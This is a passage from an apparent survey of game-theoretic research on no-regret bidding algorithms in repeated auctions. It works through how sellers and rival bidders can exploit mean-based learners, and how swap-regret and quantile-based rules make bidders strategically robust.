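with every u_i at least 0 and every x_i between 0 and 1. The displayed constraint follows in three steps.

1. At value v_i, a no-regret buyer earns at least as much as it would by always bidding v_j, apart from a vanishing amount.
2. A bid of v_j never pays more than v_j, so always bidding v_j earns at least v_i − v_j each time it wins.
3. At value v_j the buyer never bids above v_j, and lower bids don't win more often. So always bidding v_j wins in at least a share x_j of the rounds.

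No seller can earn more than the program's optimum from a no-regret buyer who never overbids, even by changing the rules in response to the bids. Against a mean-based buyer, a first-price auction with a falling reserve gets as close to the optimum as the seller likes. The reserve should fall to v_i after a share 1 − x_i of the rounds. In the example, the optimal x is 2/3, 1 and 1 for the three values, so the reserve falls to 0.25 a third of the way through. The optimal u is 0, 1/6 and 1/2, and the revenue is 7/24 a round.

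A truthful auction would have to satisfy a stricter constraint, u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j + u_j, because a buyer with value v_i could imitate a buyer with value v_j. It would then earn that buyer's profit u_j plus the difference in value on every item that buyer wins. The program omits the term u_j because external regret compares the buyer only with fixed bids. Always bidding 0.5 doesn't reproduce the behavior of a buyer with value 0.5, who drops to 0.25 when the reserve falls.

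If we put the missing term back, the buyer must keep at least 2/3 a round at value 1, instead of 1/2. This lowers the seller's revenue by 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 a round, from 7/24 to 1/4, which is the Myerson revenue. Braverman and colleagues design a learning rule that makes this comparison and so limits the seller to the Myerson revenue. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) pursues the same goal.

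Never overbidding saves the buyer only a little in the example, but it can save much more when values vary widely. Suppose values run from 1 to H and the chance that a value is at least p is 1/p. Every posted price in that range then brings in an average of 1 a round, so the Myerson revenue is 1. The average welfare is 1 + ln H, but a seller can get at most an amount of order log log H from buyers who never overbid. For H equal to a million, the welfare is about 14.8 a round and the seller gets at most about 3.7. Learning can therefore cost these buyers several times what they would pay at the Myerson price, but most of the welfare still either goes to them or is lost.

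The same ratios hold for values between 1/H and 1, since dividing every value by H only rescales the problem. The prior-free paper by Deng, Schneider and Sivan shows that a seller who doesn't know the distribution can still secure a share of the surplus of order log log H / log H. If an adversary chooses the values, the share achieved in the paper is of order 1/log H.

This protection depends on higher bids winning at least as often as lower ones. Without that rule, a seller can again take almost all the welfare, even from mean-based buyers who never overbid.

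### Several buyers

With one buyer, the seller can hand over the item in every round. With several, it can collect the whole welfare only if the item always goes to whoever values it most, so the buyers have to reveal their values through their bids and still pay the full amount. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) construct an auction that does this for any number of mean-based buyers in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*.

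Their auction runs in phases. During each phase, every possible value has a bid that stands for it.

1. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs a plain second-price auction. Buyers do best with the bid that stands for their true value, so that bid builds up the highest score.
2. In the second half, the winner pays a surcharge of twice the gap between its own value and the second-highest. If the winner's value is 1 and the runner-up's is 0.25, the winner pays 0.25 in the first half and 1.75 in the second, which averages 1. The average equals the winner's value whatever the runner-up's value is.
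3. Meanwhile, the bid that stands for the next lower value has been gaining on the buyer's usual bid, because it wins less often but at a profit. The seller ends the phase when the two are level and reassigns the bids, so that this one now stands for the buyer's own value. Then the cycle starts again.

The first few phases only set up the scores and may lose some of the welfare. With three possible values and 300 phases, this loss is at most about 1 percent, but each phase must be long enough for the buyers to settle on their bids.

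The theorem assumes that the buyers all draw their values independently from the same distribution, use mean-based rules, and consider bids of more than twice the highest possible value. Without such high bids, the surcharges wouldn't be possible. The seller doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithms the buyers use, and it needs to know the distribution only for the setup phases. Cai and colleagues reasonably call their auction "fairly impractical", but it shows that competition between buyers doesn't by itself protect them.

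With several buyers who never overbid, the natural extension of the one-buyer linear program still gives an upper bound on revenue, but the seller can't always reach it. Falling reserves are no longer always best, since another auction earns strictly more in some cases with two buyers. Cai and colleagues also show that averaging two outcomes the seller can achieve may give one that it can't, at least when the only allowed bids are the buyers' possible values. A linear program can't exactly describe a set of achievable outcomes with this property, so the best auction for several such buyers remains unknown.

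### Would a buyer really keep overpaying?

It may seem implausible that a buyer would keep paying 1 for something worth 0.5, and Braverman and colleagues agree that a more thoughtful learner would do better. But they point out that we see the mistake only because we know the seller's schedule. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly. The paper also notes that buyers may well use a standard mean-based algorithm off the shelf.

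I find this reply more convincing for the falling reserve than for the free-then-expensive auction. An advertiser can forbid bids above its value with one line of code, without knowing the seller's plans. A falling reserve gives the buyer no such warning sign, because every purchase is profitable even though the buyer pays 0.5 when it could pay 0.25. The buyer could still avoid overpaying by giving more weight to recent rounds, and Cai and colleagues note that designers commonly use algorithms that are not mean-based in changing environments.

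The seller also has to be right that the buyer reacts to the past and does not plan ahead, though the seller need not know the buyer's exact algorithm. Against a buyer who knows the seller's rules and plans for the long run, the seller may earn less than the Myerson revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) covers a seller who must learn the best price from such a buyer's behavior. If the buyer cares enough about later rounds, the seller's losses from not knowing that price grow in proportion to T.

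The game must also be long, and the buyer must remember all of it. If an advertiser restarts its agent at round 6,000 of the free-then-expensive auction, the seller has given away half the items and has to start again. The theorems have a margin of error that depends on γ, the threshold in the definition of mean-based. In Braverman and colleagues' proof for multiplicative weights with two bids, γ is about 0.11 at 10,000 rounds and 0.016 at a million. For EXP3, their γ stays above 1 until about half a billion rounds, and the theorems guarantee nothing while it does.

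EXP3 may well behave better than the proof can show, but only up to a limit. Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove in *Mean-based algorithms* that, for bandit-feedback learners that don't know how long the game will last, γ can't shrink faster than 1/√t after t rounds.

Finally, the seller must be free to change the rules during the game. If it had to run the same auction in every round, a no-regret buyer would settle on its best bid for each value, and the seller would earn no more than about the Myerson revenue. Platforms do change their auctions, as Google did in 2019, though a single change of format is very different from a schedule designed to exploit learners. The seller can fix every schedule in this section in advance, without reacting to anyone's bids, so a rule against setting reserves from a bidder's own past bids would not prevent this kind of exploitation.

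## Which learning rules cannot be exploited in this way, and what do they cost?

A mean-based buyer overpays because a bid's good early results outweigh its bad recent ones. Several learning rules avoid this by keeping regret low under a stricter definition. They need more data, more computation or more knowledge of the buyer's own values than ordinary multiplicative weights.

### Swap regret

External regret compares the learner with a single action played in every round. *Swap regret* allows a different replacement for each action the learner used. Write π for a rule that names a replacement π(b) for every action b. Then

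SwapRegret(T) = max over π of [u_1(π(b_1)) + … + u_T(π(b_T))] − [u_1(b_1) + … + u_T(b_T)].

In the three-action game, the optimizer played Top and then Bottom, and the learner played Left and then Right. The table groups the 10,000 rounds by the learner's action and shows what each action would have earned in those rounds.

| Learner played | Rounds | Left earns | Mid earns | Right earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
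| Left | 1–5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| Right | 5,501–10,000 | −4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |

The learner earned 0 in both groups, and its external regret is zero. But if it had kept Left and replaced every Right with Mid, it would have earned 4,500, so its swap regret is 4,500. This regret approaches T/2 as the 0.1 in the payoff table shrinks.

### Why low swap regret stops the optimizer

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round vanishes, no optimizer's average payoff can exceed its Stackelberg value V by more than a vanishing amount. The proof groups rounds in the same way as the table.

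1. For each learner action b, let α_b be the frequencies with which the optimizer used its own actions in the rounds where the learner played b.
2. If b is a best response to α_b, the optimizer averaged at most V in those rounds. It could have committed to α_b from the start, and V is the most it can get from any commitment.
3. If b is not a best response to α_b, some replacement for b would have earned the learner more, and the shortfall counts toward its swap regret. Since swap regret per round vanishes, either such rounds are rare or the shortfall in them is tiny. A tiny shortfall lets the optimizer earn only slightly more than V.

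In the three-action game, the optimizer's total profit is at most twice the learner's swap regret. Suppose the optimizer plays Bottom in a share p of the rounds where the learner plays Right. In those rounds the optimizer averages 4p − 2, which is twice the 2p − 1 the learner would have gained by playing Mid instead. The optimizer never profits when the learner plays Left or Mid, so those rounds can't raise its total above the bound. The 9,000 it collected is exactly twice the learner's swap regret of 4,500.

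The same theorem explains why an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions. The learner can swap actions 1 and 2 in three ways: replace every 1 with 2, replace every 2 with 1, or do both at once. External regret already covers the two single replacements, since each amounts to playing one fixed action throughout. The gain from doing both is the sum of the two separate gains, so swap regret is at most twice external regret, and an ordinary no-regret algorithm is enough. With three actions, a learner can replace Right with Mid and leave Left alone, which isn't equivalent to playing any fixed action.

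A learning rule must also have low swap regret to be safe in every game. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show that if a rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the T rounds. The game may be contrived (the optimizer needs 2^N actions if the learner has N), so a rule with high swap regret can still be safe in a particular market.

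### Building a learner with low swap regret

Blum and Mansour (2007) showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

1. Run N copies of the algorithm, one for each action. The copy for action a recommends what to do in place of a, as a set of probabilities Q_a over all the actions.
2. Find probabilities p that these recommendations leave unchanged, so that p(b) = p(1)Q_1(b) + … + p(N)Q_N(b) for every action b. Such a p always exists. It is the long-run distribution of a process that jumps from action to action according to the copies' recommendations.
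3. Draw the action to play from p.
4. Afterwards, multiply the round's payoffs by p(a) and give them to the copy for a, as its share of the round.

The regret of the copy for action a is an upper bound on what the learner could have gained by replacing a with any other action. By step 2, the copies' earnings add up to exactly what the learner earned, so the sum of the copies' regrets is an upper bound on the learner's swap regret.

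In a long three-action game, this kind of learner rarely plays Right during the first half, so the copy for Right has recorded little of Mid's early loss. When the optimizer switches to Bottom and the learner starts playing Right, that copy soon recommends Mid.

The resulting swap regret is of order √(TN ln N), compared with √(T ln N) for external regret. Ignoring constants, swap regret is about 180 with three actions and 10,000 rounds, which would limit the optimizer to about 360 instead of 9,000. With 100 possible bids, the swap regret bound is ten times the external regret bound. The learner must also solve for p in every round.

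### Buyers whose value changes

A buyer in an ad auction has a new value each round, and running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each value does not protect it from exploitation. In the free-then-expensive auction, the buyer had no external regret at any value. It had only two bids to choose from, so it had no swap regret either, yet the seller earned more than the Myerson revenue.

The seller managed this by charging different average prices for the same bid. The buyer paid an average of 0.5 when its value was 0.5, and 0.25 when its value was 0.25 and it stopped early. Each average was acceptable at the corresponding value, but a rational buyer with value 0.5 would have behaved as it did when its value was 0.25. Mansour and colleagues show that a player who runs a separate low-swap-regret learner for each value can be exploited in other games too.

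Braverman and colleagues fix this by letting the learner for each value choose either a bid or an option of the form "act as if my value were 0.25", with one such option for each lower value. If it chooses such an option, it draws its bid from that lower value's learner, which may pass the choice further down. The learner for the lowest value can choose only bids, so the process always ends.

As before, x_i is the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item at value v_i, and u_i is its average profit there. Low regret toward acting as if the value were lower means that, apart from a vanishing amount,

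u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j + u_j for every v_j below v_i.

This is the truthful-auction constraint from the previous section, with the missing term u_j restored. Having no regret about not acting like a lower-value buyer amounts to having no incentive to report a lower value.

The cap on revenue follows from an imaginary one-round sale with a menu. For each value, the menu has an entry offering the item with probability x_i at the average payment the buyer actually made at that value.

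1. By the constraint, a buyer with value v_i does at least as well with its own entry as with the entry of any lower value.
2. It may prefer the entry of a higher value. Braverman and colleagues delete every entry that costs less than the entry of some lower value, so a higher entry that remains never costs less.
3. The menu therefore brings in at least as much as the seller averaged over the real game. Since it is a one-round sale to a rational buyer, it can't bring in more than the Myerson revenue.

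In the free-then-expensive auction, a buyer with these options would stop at round 8,000 for both values 0.25 and 0.5. The seller would collect 2,000 by then and 1,000 afterwards from rounds with value 1, for a total of 3,000, which equals the Myerson revenue.

With several bidders, the method also needs options for higher values. Learners can then defer to each other in a loop, so the algorithm has to find a stable set of probabilities, as in Blum and Mansour's method. If every bidder uses this algorithm, the seller can't earn more than by running Myerson's optimal one-round auction every time.

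### Swapping whole bidding plans

In other games with private information, a learner may have useful alternatives besides pretending to have a lower value. Mansour and colleagues therefore treat the learner's choice as a whole plan, with one action for each possible value. A learner that randomizes at each value is in effect mixing plans, but different mixtures can produce the same behavior. For example, a buyer with two possible values who bids 0 or 1 with equal probability at each could be switching between "always bid 0" and "always bid 1", or between "bid 1 only when the value is high" and "bid 1 only when the value is low".

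*Polytope swap regret* is what the learner could have gained by replacing each plan with another, calculated using whichever mixture of plans consistent with its play makes this gain smallest. (The polytope is the geometric shape whose corners are the plans.) If this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value in any game of this kind. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) proves a converse. If a learner's polytope swap regret grows in proportion to T in some game where no value is negligibly rare, an optimizer can exploit the learner in some game.

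Mansour and colleagues' algorithm treats each plan as an action, and both its regret and its running time grow with the number of plans. With N actions and C values there are N^C plans, so ten bids and three values give 1,000 plans, and ten bids and ten values give ten billion.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) avoid this with *profile swap regret*, which applies a similar test to a summary of how often each combination of the two players' moves occurred over the whole game. Low profile swap regret is also necessary and sufficient for safety in these games. Their algorithm uses Blackwell approachability, a method for steering a running average toward a target set, to move this summary toward outcomes that give the optimizer no extra gain. It is efficient because it doesn't go through the plans one by one.

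### Learning over value quantiles

Auctions have more structure than general games, and a simpler method works for them. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, replace the separate learners for each value with one learner that chooses which values get each bid. It might bid 0 when the value is in the bottom half of its distribution, 0.25 in the next 30 percent, and 0.5 in the top 20 percent. A value's rank within its distribution is its *quantile*. An optimal plan never bids less at a higher value, so the three shares fully describe it.

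A bidding rule is *strategically robust* if no seller can earn more per round from it than the Myerson revenue, apart from a vanishing amount. Kumar and colleagues prove that *online gradient ascent* is strategically robust when it learns over quantiles. After each auction, this algorithm shifts the shares a little in the direction that would have raised the buyer's profit. Two papers from early 2026 show that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. Junyao Zhao's *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* converts any no-regret algorithm into a strategically robust one:

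1. Run the algorithm over the possible bids, so that it gives a probability for each.
2. Treat these probabilities as shares of the buyer's values, with the lowest values getting the lowest bids.
3. After each auction, work out how fast the buyer's expected profit would change if the share of each bid grew slightly. Give these slopes to the algorithm as the payoffs of the bids.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, independently reach the same result for a single buyer in first-price auctions.

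The proof uses one identity. Suppose that under its current plan the buyer wins with probability q, the lowest value at which it wins is w, and it pays R on average. Now suppose it makes each bid above 0 one percent less often and bids 0 instead.

- Payments fall by one percent, which saves 0.01 × R.
- The buyer wins one percent less often. It loses the items it values least among those it was winning, which are worth w each, at a cost of 0.01 × w × q.

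Let G be the net gain from this change, divided by 0.01. Then G = R − wq, or

R = wq + G.

The term wq is at most the Myerson revenue, because a seller who posts a price of w sells with probability at least q. The seller's revenue over all T rounds is therefore at most T times the Myerson revenue, plus the sum of the G's. Each G is the gain, measured by the slopes, from moving toward always bidding 0. The algorithm's regret includes a comparison with always bidding 0, so the sum of the G's can't exceed its regret bound.

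We can check this on the auction where the reserve fell from 0.5 to 0.25 after 4,000 of 12,000 rounds. Before the fall, R was 0.25 and wq was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so G was zero. Afterwards, the buyer always won and wq was still 0.25, but R was 0.3125 because the buyer still bid 0.5 when its value was 1. G was therefore 0.0625 a round, or 500 over the remaining 8,000 rounds, which is exactly the seller's excess over the Myerson revenue. A buyer learning from the slopes would have lowered its high bids in response to this positive G.

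The conversion also makes multiplicative weights safe in the free-then-expensive auction. The converted buyer keeps a single score for a bid of 1, instead of one for each value. Once it bids 1 nearly all the time, each free round adds only 0.25 to the score, the value at the margin. The score reaches about 1,500 by round 6,000, and a price of 1 then reduces it by 0.75 a round. Around round 8,000, the buyer stops bidding 1 when its value is 0.25, and soon afterwards when its value is 0.5. The seller again collects about 3,000.

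Kumar and colleagues' explanation instead stressed how gradient ascent handles an update that pushes the shares outside the allowed range. Their "agile" version corrects the shares at once and discards the overshoot. The "lazy" version keeps the overshoot in its running totals, which makes it mean-based and exploitable. Zhao's result suggests that learning over quantiles matters more than this difference, because the lazy version is also robust when it learns over them. It is still unknown whether agile gradient ascent is robust when it runs separately for each value.

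The slopes in step 3 are essential. Cai, Luo and colleagues give an example in which the buyer's plans earn 0.186 a round while the best fixed plan earns 0.176. The buyer's external regret is negative, yet the seller averages 0.141, more than the Myerson revenue of 0.125. The buyer bids higher than it needs to after the reserve falls, but external regret doesn't reflect this because the best fixed plan makes a similar mistake and does worse overall.

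### What the protection costs

The table compares the main rules for bidders, with T rounds, K possible bids and n bidders. It omits constants. "Excess" means the seller's total revenue beyond the Myerson revenue.

| Rule | Regret | Excess | Must know its value distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as if the value were lower (Braverman and colleagues) | T^(7/8) for continuous values | T^(3/4) for a fixed list of values | No |
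| Gradient ascent over quantiles (Kumar and colleagues) | √(TK) | √(TK) | Yes |
| Converted multiplicative weights (Zhao) | √(T log K) | n√(T log K) | Yes |
| The same with estimated values, one buyer (Cai, Luo and colleagues) | √(T(log K + log T)) | √(T(log K + log T)) | No |

The rule by Braverman and colleagues learns slowly. Its bound grows as T^(7/8), which is about 178,000 over a million rounds, while √T is 1,000. Converted multiplicative weights learns much faster, and its regret is the best possible up to constants. For one buyer with 100 possible bids, the excess over a million rounds is at most about 2,100, which is below one percent of the Myerson revenue of 250,000 in the three-value example. At 10,000 rounds the bound is about nine percent, so it still allows some exploitation.

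Cai, Luo and colleagues can even bound the excess by a constant independent of T. The proof requires low regret only against always bidding 0, so they combine multiplicative weights with a safeguard against doing worse than that strategy. The buyer's ordinary regret rises only slightly.

The fast rules require the buyer to know how its values are distributed. Bidding software could probably estimate this from its own records, and Cai, Luo and colleagues show how to do so safely. They shift the estimated distribution slightly downward, because a buyer that overestimates its values might accept a cap above the true Myerson revenue. Kumar and colleagues have a version that treats the values as uniformly distributed, whatever their true distribution. Its guarantees are weaker when there are many bids or when values cluster tightly, but it gives advertisers almost no reason to misreport their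 values. All these guarantees assume that values come from the same distribution throughout, which may not hold for an advertiser whose demand is seasonal.

The fast rules also need full feedback, even after rounds the buyer wins. If the platform reports fake competing bids, as in the model by Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, the slopes will be wrong. The slower rule by Braverman and colleagues works with bandit feedback, so a buyer that doesn't trust the platform's reports can still use it.

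Zhao's theorem also restricts the seller, though only mildly. The seller can change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. Most real formats satisfy both conditions. With several bidders, the theorem assumes that all of them use converted rules, so it doesn't cover how much a seller can take when only some do.

Finally, a cap on the seller's revenue is weaker than a guarantee of safety in every game. Zhao notes that agile gradient ascent can have high swap regret, so by Mansour and colleagues' result an optimizer can exploit it in some other game. A company that reused its robust bidding software to set retail prices would have no guarantee against exploitation. Even in auctions, the cap doesn't stop a rival bidder from manipulating the buyer.

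### Is an unexploitable rule a good one?

A buyer that bids 0 in every auction is perfectly robust, as Cai, Luo and colleagues point out, but it never wins anything. Robustness is useful only with low regret, and even both together don't guarantee the buyer the best possible result.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compare learning rules by how well each does against every possible optimizer, when the optimizer plays its best strategy against that rule. One rule *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well against all optimizers and clearly better against some. They show that multiplicative weights and other standard mean-based rules are dominated, so a learner could switch to a better rule without doing worse against any optimizer. Rules with low swap regret are *Pareto-optimal*, so no other rule dominates them.

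This is a good argument for low swap regret, but a Pareto-optimal rule can still do worse than another rule against a particular opponent. Some of the workers and buyers in the earlier examples gained from being exploitable.

Strategic robustness can also conflict with policy regret. Against the seller in the example by Agrawal and colleagues, a buyer with low policy regret pays about 1.8 a round. A strategically robust buyer can't pay more than 1.33 on average, so it must have high policy regret. It spends many rounds in bad standing and earns less than the 0.2 a round it would get by always bidding 1.8. A seller that can see the buyer won't pay has a reason to drop the scheme and post a price of 2, which leaves the buyer with 0.33. But if the seller has already committed to the scheme, the buyer would have done better to pay.

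## Can a rival bidder, or an agent's own user, gain by manipulating the learning?

A seller profits when a learner bids too high, while a rival bidder benefits when the learner bids low, because the rival can then win at a lower price. An agent's own user can leave the bidding to the agent and change the value it works with.

### A rival that teaches the learner to bid low

In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao study a repeated first-price auction between two bidders, a learner and a rival. The learner uses a mean-based rule and has a fresh private value each round. The rival knows the distribution of these values but not the current value. The learner wins ties.

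In the smallest version of the example, each item is worth 1 to the rival and 2 or 4 to the learner, with equal probability. For simplicity, suppose the only possible bids are 0 and 0.5. The rival then profits only when it bids 0.5 and the learner bids 0, which earns it 0.5.

Suppose the rival commits to bidding 0.5 in a random share p of the rounds. A learner with value v earns v(1 − p) on average by bidding 0 and v − 0.5 by bidding 0.5, so it bids 0 as long as p is at most 0.5/v, which is 1/4 at value 2 and 1/8 at value 4. With p = 1/8, the rival wins whenever it bids 0.5 and earns 1/16 a round. With p = 1/4, it bids 0.5 twice as often but wins only when the learner's value is 2, so it again earns 1/16 a round. This is the rival's Stackelberg value, which comes to 1,750 over 28,000 rounds.

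The rival can do better by placing all its zero bids first.

| Rounds | Rival bids | Learner bids at value 2 | Learner bids at value 4 | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21,001–24,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 24,001–28,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

During the first 21,000 rounds, the learner wins for free by bidding 0. A bid of 0.5 would earn it 0.5 less each round, so the bid of 0 builds up a lead of 10,500 in total earnings. Once the rival starts bidding 0.5, the learner needs to bid 0.5 to win, which would earn it 3.5 a round at value 4 and 1.5 at value 2. The lead therefore lasts 3,000 rounds at value 4 and 7,000 at value 2. The rival earns 2,500 in total, 43 percent more than its Stackelberg value, and the learner's external regret is zero at both values.

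The gain comes from the rival's uncertainty about the learner's value. If the value were always 2, the same schedule would earn the rival 3,500, but the rival could earn as much by bidding 0.5 in a random quarter of the rounds. Rubinstein and Zhao prove more generally that when the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, no rival can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner in a first-price auction, apart from a vanishing amount.

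1. A mean-based learner's bids are predictable, so the rival loses almost nothing by fixing its whole schedule in advance.
2. The rival can replace every bid that would have lost, or that exceeds its own value, with 0. It earns at least as much as before, and the learner has even less reason to bid high.
3. Against the resulting schedule, always bidding 0 is nearly the learner's best response. The rival could have committed to the same mix of bids from the start, so it earns no more than its Stackelberg value.

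When the learner's value varies, no single mix of bids suits every value, because a learner with a higher value needs to see more zero bids before it will bid 0. In the full example, the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^m. The value just below the top has probability 1/2, the next one down 1/4, and so on, and the top value is as rare as the lowest. Each time the value doubles, the most the rival could earn against it if it were known roughly halves, but the higher value is also twice as likely, except at the top. Nearly all the values are therefore about equally worth targeting, but a fixed mix can target only about one of them. The rival instead targets them from highest to lowest in m phases, bidding more aggressively each time, and collects a constant fraction of what each is worth to it.

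The rival therefore earns more than its Stackelberg value by a factor that grows in proportion to m. The constants in the proof are very loose and guarantee a gain only when there are more than 300 possible values, although the gain in the example above appears with two. The plan also needs just two bidders, because a third who bid 0.3 in every round would stop the learner from winning with bids of 0.

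### Is low polytope swap regret necessary?

A learner with low polytope swap regret would have been safe from this rival. Rubinstein and Zhao prove the converse, that a learner without this guarantee is exploitable in some game. Their proof takes a sequence of play on which the learner has high polytope swap regret and builds a new game around it, in which the optimizer has a separate action for each of the T rounds. The proof shows that suitable payoffs for the optimizer exist but doesn't say what they are. Any proof of the converse has to enlarge the game somewhat, because some learners with high polytope swap regret can't be exploited by any optimizer using only the original number of actions. So high polytope swap regret doesn't show that a bidder is exploitable in the auctions it actually takes part in.

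The result also concerns learners that see only their own payoffs. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that sees the optimizer's actions needs only to keep its profile swap regret low, which is a weaker condition.

Rubinstein and Zhao make the strong guarantee easier to achieve in first-price auctions, where the learner can ignore every plan that bids less at a higher value. With ten possible bids and ten possible values, this reduces the number of plans from ten billion to 92,378, which is still a lot to track.

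### Why the losing agent doesn't learn to bid its value

Rival users may also manipulate the learning without bidding themselves. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) studies two users who each report a value to a software agent. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. Each agent runs a no-regret algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, and never bids more than its user's reported value. The users' true values stay the same throughout.

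Suppose two users report values of 1 and 0.5 to their agents, which bid in a second-price auction. Bidding one's value is the best policy there, and if both agents did so, the first would win and pay 0.5. In the simulations, the first agent wins but pays only about 0.27 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the average price stays below 0.5 when both agents run multiplicative weights.

1. For the agent with value 0.5, a bid of 0.5 never does worse than a lower bid, so its probability never falls. If bids move in steps of 0.01, the agent has 51 possible bids and starts with equal weights, so it bids 0.5 at least one time in 51.
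2. In those rounds, the other agent needs a bid above 0.5 to be sure of winning. Its lower bids fall steadily behind, and it soon almost stops using them.
3. From then on, the agent with value 0.5 loses every auction, whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so multiplicative weights stops changing their weights.
4. The weights freeze while they are still spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. They lean somewhat toward higher bids, which won a few auctions early on.
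5. The winner pays the loser's bid, so it pays the average of this frozen distribution. An even spread would give 0.25, and the early wins raise this to about 0.27.

Running the algorithm for longer doesn't help. A smaller learning rate makes the early stage longer but each change in the weights smaller, so the total change stays bounded.

A stricter kind of regret wouldn't help either. No bid up to 0.5 would have earned the losing agent anything after the early stage, so it adds no regret from then on by any of the measures described so far. Besides truthful bidding, the second-price auction has many equilibria in which the loser bids less than its value, and low regret doesn't favor the truthful one. Earlier work that Kolumbus and Nisan cite gets truthful bidding only by making all the agents bid at random for a long time first.

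The proof covers multiplicative weights and doesn't establish how far the price falls. The figure of 0.27 comes from simulations, where several other algorithms also produced averages of 0.26 to 0.27 over 50,000 auctions. One of these algorithms gave more weight to recent rounds, which could protect a buyer from a seller's falling reserve but doesn't help here.

Search platforms sell several ad positions at once with a generalized second-price auction. In a simulation with two positions, the bids again settled into a spread-out pattern instead of truthful bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan expect platforms with many advertisers and changing values to lose less revenue than their two-bidder simulations suggest, but they don't know how much less.

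### Reporting a false value to one's own agent

Since the winner pays less than the loser's value, a user can gain by overstating their value to their own agent. Suppose that the first user's true value is 0.4 and the second user truthfully reports 0.5. If the first user reports 0.4, their agent loses almost every auction. If the first user reports 1, their agent behaves as in the simulation above, winning almost every auction and paying about 0.27. The user then earns about 0.13 per auction, or about 6,500 over 50,000 auctions.

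A user gains slightly more by reporting an even higher value. The user's agent then almost never bids below 0.5, even at the start, so the losing agent no longer wins early on and the price falls toward 0.25. In general, the winner pays about half of what the other user reported. Exaggerating is therefore profitable as long as the other user's report is less than about twice the exaggerator's true value.

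The second user can't easily undo this. To win, it would have to report more than 1, and its agent would then pay at least half of the first user's report. That is about what an item is worth to the second user, so it has little to gain by winning. The items then go to the user who values them less, and the seller receives about 0.27 per auction instead of the 0.4 it would get from truthful bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria of this type and no good reason to expect one rather than another, so the seller's revenue is hard to predict.

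### Why the truth pays in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so it gains by bidding less. When it bids too low, the loser can profit again from higher bids, so the loser keeps learning. Kolumbus and Nisan show that if the long-run frequencies of the bids settle down, two mean-based agents end up close to the second-price outcome. The argument below uses reported values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in steps of 0.01.

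1. The agent with value 1 doesn't keep bidding above 0.51, because 0.51 already beats every bid the other agent can make.
2. Suppose that the lowest bid that both agents regularly make is 0.3. It wins only against another 0.3, and only half the time. A bid of 0.31 would win every one of those auctions at almost the same price, so a mean-based agent would drop 0.3.
3. Suppose that one agent's lowest regular bid is below the other's. That bid never wins. If it belongs to the agent with value 1, a bid of 0.51 would do better. If it belongs to the other agent and the agent with value 1 sometimes bids below 0.48, a bid of 0.48 would sometimes win at a profit.
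4. The only patterns left have both agents bidding within about two steps of 0.5, and the agent with value 1 almost always wins.

The users' reports therefore compete, in effect, in a second-price auction. A user's report affects whether its agent wins but not the price, which the other user's report sets. Reporting the true value is then a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other user reports, apart from small losses from the bid steps and early learning. The table shows what happens to the user whose true value is 0.4 when the other reports 0.5.

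| User's report | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | Loses, earns 0 | Loses, earns 0 |
| 1 | Wins, pays about 0.27, earns about 0.13 | Wins, pays about 0.50, loses about 0.10 |

This is the reverse of the advice for a person bidding directly, who should tell the truth only in the second-price auction.

The first-price result depends on two conditions, the first being that the bid frequencies settle. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations suggest that they do for multiplicative weights, but very slowly when both users report the same value, and they leave this as a conjecture.

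The second is that the agents are mean-based. Low external regret isn't enough. Suppose that both users have a value of 1 and their agents always bid the same amount, cycling evenly through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each agent wins half the time and earns about 0.271 a round. The best fixed bid in steps of 0.01 would earn about 0.265, so neither agent has any regret, yet the seller gets 0.46 on average instead of 1. This is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. Some no-regret algorithms settle into this pattern, but they have to be designed for it.

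Agents with low swap regret also reach the second-price outcome in this setting. In the simulations in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026), where values vary, average revenue is also close to the expected second-highest value. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the mean-based result to two agents facing a reserve price, where the winning bid almost always settles at the larger of the reserve and the lower of their two values.

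### Two ad positions

Users can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents when a first-price auction sells more than one position. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate two positions, the lower of which gets half as many clicks, and two users who both value a click at 1. Each agent gets a position and pays its own bid per click. The agents raise their bids together in small steps until the top position is no longer worth the price. Then one agent drops its bid to 0, the other follows, and the bids start rising again.

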